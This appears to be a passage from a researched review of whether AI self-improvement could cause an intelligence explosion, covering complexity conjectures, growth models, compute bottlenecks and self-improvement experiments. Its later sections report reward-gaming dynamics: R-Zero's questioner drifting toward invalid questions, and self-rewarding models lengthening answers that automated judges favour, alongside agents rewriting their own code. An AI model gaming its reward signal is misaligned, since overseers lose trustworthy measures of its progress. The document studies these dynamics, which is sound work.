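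The constants make the method much less practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the method does nothing cleverer than exhaustive search until a formula has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could hold a formula that large. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the clause-learning solvers people already use.

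So a supposed law of computing turned out to be false, but no practical program ran any faster as a result. The results derived from ETH and SETH lost their support, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true. For example, comparing two strings may really take about *n*² steps, but that claim now needs a different justification.

P versus NP remains open, and most other hard problems are as hard as before. The best exact methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2^*n* steps for *n* cities. The new method does not help because translating the problem into 3-SAT produces too many variables. A simple translation uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a position on the tour, so 30 cities need at least 900 variables. Even with the new method's saving on 2⁹⁰⁰ steps, this would take longer than the existing methods, which need only about 2³⁰.

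### Conjectured limits after October 2026

Some conjectured limits were also proved in the same few months. One of them concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. Both start by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, in every possible way. The permanent adds up all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to calculate the permanent. This would be an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

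Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of this conjecture on 23 November. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the roughly 2^*n* operations of the best known method. Aaronson notes that both proofs end with a diagonalisation, the technique that rules out H in the halting problem.

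A day later OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's time. The usual method takes about *n*³ steps, and many experts had expected the best possible method to take close to *n*². Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For tables 10,000 numbers wide, *n*^(9/4) is a thousandth of *n*³. This limits how fast a self-improving machine could multiply such tables, but the limit is well above the speed of today's chips, and the methods that approach it may have constant factors as large as those of the ETH method.

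| Conjecture | What it would limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Exact methods for 3-SAT | False |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Guaranteed approximations | Proved |
| VP ≠ VNP | Algebraic methods for the permanent | Proved |
| Matrix multiplication can approach *n*² steps | Nothing, as it was a hope of unlimited progress | False: the exponent is 9/4 |
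| P ≠ NP | Polynomial-time methods for all of NP | Open |

Sceptics can take some comfort from the table, because AI has confirmed more limits than it has broken. But the examples are not a random sample, so they are a poor guide to conjectures in general. The failure of ETH shows that an argument from a conjectured limit can be no more certain than the conjecture, and that decades of failure by human experts to break a limit are weaker evidence for it than they seemed. Aaronson lowered his probability that P does not equal NP from 97 to 95 per cent when ETH fell, then raised it to 96 after the proofs about the permanent.

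Experts have also been poor at predicting when such questions would be settled. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in January that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away, but it arrived the same year. Fortnow doubts that AI will settle P versus NP soon, because he thinks the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with by itself. But Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

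Resolving whether P equals NP would matter less to the singularity than it might seem. As Basu and Sabin point out, a proof that P equals NP need not provide a method fast enough to use, and the refutation of ETH shows that a valid algorithm can be useless in practice. A proof that P does not equal NP would confirm Walsh's premise, but most of Branwen's reply already assumes it.

### How far quantum computers could help

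Walsh limited his argument to machines that follow traditional models of computation, so some of it might not apply to a new kind of machine. Quantum computers are the most developed candidate. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers that is exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps. Grover's method works on almost any search, but it reduces 2^*n* steps only to 2^(*n*/2), which is still exponential. A self-improving machine would gain far more if speed-ups like Shor's were common.

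Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that they are not, at least for one broad type of question. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence has now proved the conjecture with an internal Claude model. It concerns yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits, and it counts how many bits a computer has to read. If a quantum computer can answer after *T* reads, an ordinary computer can answer for most strings after a number of reads that is polynomial in *T*. The argument runs as follows:

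1. The probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, and its degree *d* is at most 2*T*. Robert Beals and colleagues showed this in 1998.
2. Unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has an influence of about 1/*d*⁶ or more. A bit's influence is how much the value changes, on average, when that bit flips. This is the step that the AI proved.
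3. The ordinary computer reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial and repeats. Once no influential bits are left, the polynomial is nearly constant, and its value gives the answer.

The guarantee is loose. With ten quantum reads, the bit's influence might be as low as one in 64 million, so the ordinary computer could need far more reads. The theorem also doesn't count the time the computer spends working out which bit to read next.

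The theorem is much narrower than some people took it to be. When the computer scientist Pedro Domingos announced that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", Aaronson replied that the proof rules out only a type of speed-up that he and Ambainis had already guessed did not exist. Shor's method is unaffected because it works on a sequence that repeats at regular intervals, which is far from random. The theorem also does not cover problems that ask for a solution rather than a yes or no, and in 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found one of these with an exponential quantum speed-up even on random data.

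Quantum computers could still simulate physics and chemistry far faster than ordinary ones. This might help a machine design materials for better chips, though it would not speed up every part of its work on a successor. It also weakens one of Naam's examples, since he used molecular simulation to show how quickly real problems exceed a computer's capacity.

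## Whether diminishing returns would stop self-improvement

A self-improving machine's progress could dwindle well before it reached any limit of physics or mathematics, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Sceptics have based this argument on chess programs, the behaviour of hard problems and the history of research. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion accept that returns diminish, but doubt that they diminish fast enough to cancel out the effect of having more and more machines doing the research.

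### Felten's chess argument

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, based his argument on chess in a post on the blog of CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy. He noted that exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. A savings account that pays 1 per cent grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially from the 1980s onwards, yet chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of skill, rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time.

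Felten suggested that designing machines might be like chess. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time *T* grows roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. Between the 100th day and the 1,000th, its intelligence would increase about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for linear growth. Felten, who had studied complexity theory, found it "very plausible" that machine design works this way, but he didn't claim to know.

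The straight line depends on the scale, because Elo is logarithmic. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength, and nothing about chess makes either description more correct. Likewise, if "intelligence" in Felten's formula is on a scale like Elo, converting *T* log *T* into odds gives faster-than-exponential growth.

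Changing the scale doesn't refute Felten's argument, though. Ord shows that if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does so on the same date, but Felten's formula never reaches infinity on either scale. His argument therefore rests on the assumption that a machine's contribution to designing its successor grows only with the logarithm of its ability. Chess ratings can't test that assumption, because chess programs don't design their successors. A better test would measure how much faster research goes when the researchers become more able or more numerous.

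### Problems with a hard core

*Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012) is a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book that the economist John Quiggin wrote the same year. He makes a related argument that if part of a problem is exponentially difficult, a faster computer soon finishes the easy parts. Progress on the rest is then at best linear, even while the cost of computing falls exponentially. He thought weather forecasting had reached this point. If each extra day of accurate forecast took ten times as much computation, and computing became ten times cheaper every five years, forecasters would gain one day every five years.

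That conclusion holds only if costs keep falling at the same rate, and an intelligence explosion would make them fall faster. If the next tenfold saving took two and a half years and the one after that fifteen months, forecasters would gain days faster and faster. A hard core makes progress linear only when the underlying growth is steadily exponential. Branwen's reply to Walsh also applies, since many tasks don't need an exact solution to the hard part.

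Quiggin also proposed an economic test, asking whether people spend more or less in total on computing as it gets cheaper. If they spend more, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and pulls overall growth towards the pace of Moore's law. If they spend less, computing becomes almost free and stops contributing much to growth. He thought the singularity was still best treated as science fiction, but he would not rule out a few years of extremely fast growth. The commenter JW Mason replied that the value of America's stock of computers at current prices had risen only 3 per cent between 2001 and 2011, and concluded "no singularity for us".

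The spending has since changed direction. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This shows that investors expect a large demand for computing. It is weaker evidence that machines can improve themselves, since that demand could come just from people using chatbots.

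### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They found that productivity in semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, as Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Moore's law continued only because the industry used far more labour and capital. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch.

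Thorstad gives two more examples of diminishing returns. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Machines might be better than people at keeping track of what is already known, which would help a little. But Thorstad thinks the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove the difficulty.

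He is probably right about the pond, but the semiconductor figures don't show that self-improvement would fade. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21.5 times. An eighteenfold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures, about seven for computing hardware in general and five for graphics processors, but warns that both may be too high.

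The number of chip researchers didn't double with each doubling of transistors, because transistors can't do research. If it had, the industry would have had far more researchers than it needed. With automated research, better software would supply more researchers. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. This is true, but the workforce would compound over the same cycles, so whether diminishing returns would stop self-improvement depends on whether productivity falls faster than the workforce grows.

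### Thorstad's wider case

Thorstad attacks the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks this claim needs very strong evidence and that its defenders have supplied little. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, whose talent for design exceeded the average person's by a relatively small amount but produced the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that talent for design differs from general intelligence.

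Thorstad's example of accelerating growth that didn't last is world population. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The forecast Thorstad cites instead has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth slowed because families had fewer children, for reasons the model left out, and not because population had reached a physical limit. A self-improving machine's progress could slow for a similarly ordinary reason that nobody has modelled.

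Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. He invites anyone who objects to these measures to find one that grows exponentially.

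*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a measure that does, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The evaluation organisation METR found that the time horizon of leading models doubled every four to seven months on software and research tasks. But Ord notes that the time horizon could go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly. The same improvement, plotted as accuracy, would be a rise to 100 per cent.

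So the choice of scale can't settle the dispute. Even if Thorstad is right about his hypothesis, there could still be a singularity in the sense of growth that people can't predict or control. Ord points out that if machines made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year. That could cause trouble even if no machine were orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human.

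### The growth model

Forethought gives an example in which research gets harder as the workforce grows. One machine researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and all later doublings, however many there are, would finish within eight months of the start. Returns diminish in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last and slows down if it needs more.

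The general version adapts a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much research work a fixed set of computers can do with it, and let *L* be research effort. Software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *A*^(1−*β*) × *L*^*λ*

- ***β*** describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage gain. If it is 1, the same effort brings the same absolute gain, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.
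- ***λ*** describes how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- ***δ*** is a constant that sets the units.

Dividing by *A* gives software's growth rate, *δL*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. While people do the research, this rate stays constant only if *L*^*λ* grows as fast as *A*^*β*. Software then doubles *λ*/*β* times for each doubling of research effort *L*, and this ratio is called the returns to research, *r*. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so *r* is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

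Now suppose that machines take over all the research while the stock of computers stays fixed. Better software then means proportionately more research labour, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the growth rate, and collecting the constants into *k*, gives

growth rate = *k* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

If *r* is above 1, meaning *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as software improves. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, contrary to Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the threshold where the gain from self-improvement overtakes the growing difficulty of research, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

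Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ*−*β*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long. With *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.8, that is 2^0.2, or about 1.15 times as long. With *λ* = 1.2 it is only 0.87 times as long. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, but *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.8 give the same 0.87. If the first doubling takes a month, small differences in the exponent soon matter a great deal:

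| Total gain in software | *β* = 1, *λ* = 0.8 | *β* = 1, *λ* = 1 | *β* = 1, *λ* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 20 months | 10 months | 5.8 months |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 8.4 years | 20 months | 7.2 months |
| About a trillionfold (40 doublings) | 143 years | 40 months | 7.7 months |

The right-hand column approaches infinity after 7.7 months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. In the left-hand column, progress slows but never stops. In the long run software grows with the fifth power of time, so it always doubles again eventually. Progress can also be fast early in a slowdown. Forethought calculates that with *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in slightly under a year.

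Sceptics who predict a stall therefore need more than diminishing returns of this kind. But the formula can't rule out a stall, because it makes returns diminish in the same way at every level. As Ord notes, this uniformity is a by-product of using a simple power law, and other equations easily produce a halt.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before machines do the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Tadepalli collected the figures below for chess and language models, and the others come from Forethought's survey.

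| What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Range, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | |

Felten's example, chess, has the lowest value of *r* and so best supports his argument. The estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central figures for three areas of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

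Forethought also estimates *r* at about 4 for algorithms in general, but this estimate deserves little weight. Forethought divides a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The 28 per cent is Sherry and Thompson's figure for problems with a billion items. For problems with a thousand items, they found 6 per cent, which would put *r* slightly below 1.

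Most of the other estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers, although the average researcher may have become better or worse. Many also measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. To account for what the studies leave out, Forethought allows up to a doubling of *r* for improvements that multiply the gains from training, such as fine-tuning, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power grew throughout the period but stays fixed in the model. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they change *r* by more than most of the estimates differ from 1.

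Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too, since a value of *r* from the past decade describes only part of the curve. Forethought accepts that *r* must fall to zero as software approaches its limits. How fast it falls matters as much as its present value, but nobody has measured that rate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop more directly. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived, which would make the loop too weak at present, but they find evidence that the gain has been rising.

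### Whether fixed compute would block experiments

The growth model includes only labour as an input to research, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. A company with a fixed number of chips might gain little from a billion machine researchers, because they would have to wait to use the chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a formula. If *K* is compute for research and *L* is labour, effective research effort is

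*F* = [*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *γ* is the weight of compute, and *σ* describes how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, enough additional labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the amount of compute sets a maximum for *F*. With *σ* = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula reduces to *F* = 2/(1/*K* + 1/*L*). With one unit of each input, *F* is 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it only to 2.

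Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that labour could easily replace compute. They then estimated *σ* again, assuming that the useful quantity is the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest training run. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments. The second estimate was about zero, which means that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

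The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio of research to training computing at OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also inferred many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

Better methods for learning from small experiments might get around the problem. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But such a fixed saving raises the maximum only once. To keep removing the bottleneck, machines would have to learn from ever smaller experiments, but the transformer's advantage over older networks barely shows in small experiments. Machines could also waste fewer experiments by finding bugs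 beforehand and stopping unpromising runs early. The evidence on compute seems mixed, as Chan and colleagues say.

Even if compute were a strict bottleneck, software progress would slow but not stop. Research effort would stay at its maximum, and with *β* = 1 each doubling of software would take twice as long as the last, which would rule out an explosion.

### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

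The basic growth model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Each has its own version of *r*, and an explosion with fixed hardware and a fixed human staff requires both to be above 1.

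Fast improvement in either efficiency or capability can't make up for slow improvement in the other. If capability lags, machines finish their own tasks almost at once and wait for people to do the rest, and if efficiency lags, the same limited computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that each year AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient to run and the number of researchers at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Software efficiency therefore doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, just above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli starts from the growth of time horizons since 2023, attributes 46 per cent of it to software, and assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This gives an *r* of 3.45, so efficiency looks like the more likely obstacle.

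These inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew random values from their plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 per cent figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. It shows that the available evidence is compatible with either outcome. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together.

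Estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, and using it alone would put *r* at about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, because a new design as good as the transformer would help greatly at today's scale even if computers never got faster. But it is a reason for caution about assuming that progress would continue at its past rate with fixed hardware.

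Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely than the simulation suggests. It also assumes people always do some of the work, and it does not account separately for machines with better research judgement than any human. Dropping that assumption or including such machines could make an explosion more likely.

### The time each generation takes

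In the growth equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company first has to design a new model, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite even in theory.

If every generation takes at least three months, no more than four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after any number of years is finite, however quickly the gains increase. Infinite growth by a fixed date requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit in before then. Halving the time with each generation is quick enough, but shrinking it as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is not, because the sum of those times grows without limit.

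Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developers can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system. Chan and colleagues estimate that current training runs can take three months or more. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If a method makes training 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. This could shorten generations for a while, though they would still have to test the resulting model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that checking improvements may take more resources over time.

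Ord therefore thinks AI progress could plausibly go through four phases. It would be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as machines take over and generations become shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than before. It would then level off as the machines approach a ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a similar S-shaped curve and says that nobody knows when the levelling-off would begin.

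This makes it hard to recognise an explosion while it is happening. If an AI system's ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, growth would be accelerating. But Ord shows that this pattern could continue for ever without reaching infinity. He concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude a mathematical singularity unless one assumes the shape of the curve. The difference between a singularity and growth that only keeps accelerating might not matter much to people trying to keep control of the machines.

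### Counting generations below a ceiling

A ceiling does what diminishing returns in the growth model can't do, and eventually brings improvement to a halt. The number of generations before that depends on how much each one gains. Suppose software has 13 orders of magnitude of room, the higher of the speculative estimates that start from the efficiency of human learning. If every generation needs a three-month training run, the room lasts as follows:

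| Gain in each generation | Generations before the ceiling | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 43 | 11 years |
| Tenfold | 13 | 3 years and 3 months |
| Hundredfold | 6.5 | 1 year and 8 months |
| Thousandfold | 4.3 | 1 year and 1 month |

If each generation brought a hundredfold gain, self-improvement would stall after six or seven generations, consistent with premise 4, but software would by then be ten trillion times as efficient as at the start. Nobody has seen software alone bring a hundredfold gain in three months, so the faster rows are illustrations, not forecasts. Still, a great deal could change in "a few generations", so a sceptic who offers that phrase as reassurance also has to argue that each generation's gain would be small.

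Thorstad's doubts about scale are useful here, because a ten-trillion-fold gain in efficiency wouldn't make a system ten trillion times as intelligent. By Davidson and colleagues' comparison, it would equal a little over four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That would still be a large advance if it started from a machine that could already do all of AI research.

The ceiling could slow progress only near the end or much earlier. In the logistic equation, which Ord uses as a simple example, the drag on growth is proportional to how much of the maximum the machine has reached. A machine at a hundredth of the maximum grows only 1 per cent more slowly than it would without a ceiling, so the ceiling's effect would be barely noticeable over the first 11 of the 13 orders of magnitude. Alternatively, *r* might decline steadily with each order of magnitude. If it started at 1.2 and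 fell linearly to zero at the ceiling, it would drop below 1 after about two orders of magnitude. Progress would accelerate until then and slow down over the remaining eleven.

The ceiling could also be much lower. Ord lists several obstacles that machines might meet before any limit on intelligence itself, including the best performance possible with neural networks, a lack of suitable training data, and weaknesses in the first system that it can't correct in its successors. If such an obstacle meant that software could become only ten thousand times as efficient, two generations with hundredfold gains would reach the limit. The total gain would equal about one and a third jumps of the size that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4.

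## What self-improving systems have achieved so far

Several research groups have run self-improving systems for ten, eighty or a hundred rounds. The gains usually shrink, and some systems end up worse than they began. No experiment has yet shown gains that keep growing from one generation to the next, as an intelligence explosion would require. Evidence from inside one AI company, Anthropic, supports the idea of a singularity more but is harder to interpret, because people and new computers also contribute to the company's progress.

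The experiments differ in what the system may change. Some change a model's weights by training it on data it has produced. Others keep the weights fixed and change the surrounding code, which supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. A few also change the procedure that proposes and tests improvements, and these come closest to what I. J. Good described.

### Models that train on their own answers

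An early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University. A version of the language model Llama 2 wrote several answers to each prompt, graded them itself, and trained to prefer its best answers to its worst. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 10 per cent of the time before this training and 20 per cent after two rounds, with about half the gain in each round. But two rounds are too few to show a trend, and the answers more than doubled in length, which matters because automated judges tend to favour long answers.

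According to *Dr. Zero* (2026), later methods also needed no human-written prompts. R-Zero, from 2025, starts with two copies of one model. One copy, the questioner, learns to write mathematics problems, and the other, the solver, learns to answer them. Since nobody supplies the right answers, the solver attempts each problem many times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner earns the highest reward when about half the attempts agree on that answer, because such a problem is presumably neither too easy nor too hard.

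Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a small model with four billion weights and tracked its average score on seven mathematics tests. The score peaked in round three and then fell well below the original model's. The decline was largely due to bad questions. R-Zero rewards questions that make the solver's answers disagree, which favours questions with missing conditions or contradictions as well as difficult ones. By round five, only 40 per cent of all questions and 28 per cent of those selected for training were valid.

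The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types made up 17 per cent of the training questions in round one and 69 per cent in round five. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it detects repeats by comparing wording, so it often misses the same exercise in different words.

To check whether invalid questions harmed training, Li and colleagues trained the model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, one with 507 invalid questions and one with those questions repaired. The model scored 46.5 after training on the first version and 49.9 after the second.

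They then built R-Quest, which trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the original model to detect repeated ones.

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original model | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Best score in the first five rounds | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| Score after ten rounds | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Valid questions in round one | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round ten | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
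| Valid questions with a correct majority answer, round ten | 2.1% | 54.7% |

R-Quest prevents the collapse, but its gains don't accelerate. The first five rounds raised the best score by 5.5 points and the next five by only 0.3. The method also relied on a much stronger outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the examples used to train the solver to spot invalid questions.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a similar pattern in DiagEvo, a system that diagnoses its own errors and targets them in practice. Its average score in mathematics rose for five rounds to 72.3 per cent, then fell to 72.0 and then 71.4. In a version that explored freely without diagnosis, the share of self-generated answers that were correct fell from 83 per cent in round one to 65 per cent in round five.

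These failures come from unreliable marking, so they don't show that every model must deteriorate when it trains on its own output. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model on programming tasks it sets itself and checks its answers by running the code. Similarly, the rules of Go determined who won AlphaGo Zero's games. Self-training with a reliable check can continue for much longer than self-training that treats the model's most common answer as correct.

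### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test, which also avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem. Their system started with a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed.

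In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker agents lets the system return to a line of development that looked poor at first.

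After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. It had gained more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts and choosing the best. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

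A control experiment tested whether the improved agents were also better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the modifications, instead of letting improved agents write later ones. The resulting agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is some of the best evidence for a recursive effect, though the full system's final agent only roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed.

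The experiment assumes that an agent that scores well at coding will have good descendants, but an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead rates an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works within a fixed budget to improve programs for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if the new version scores higher on data it hasn't seen. Neither loop changes the weights of the underlying models.

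Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own research agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two of the seven accepted rewrites came from the first six proposals, five from the next 79, and none from the last 14. In two further runs, the outer agent accepted only two and four rewrites.

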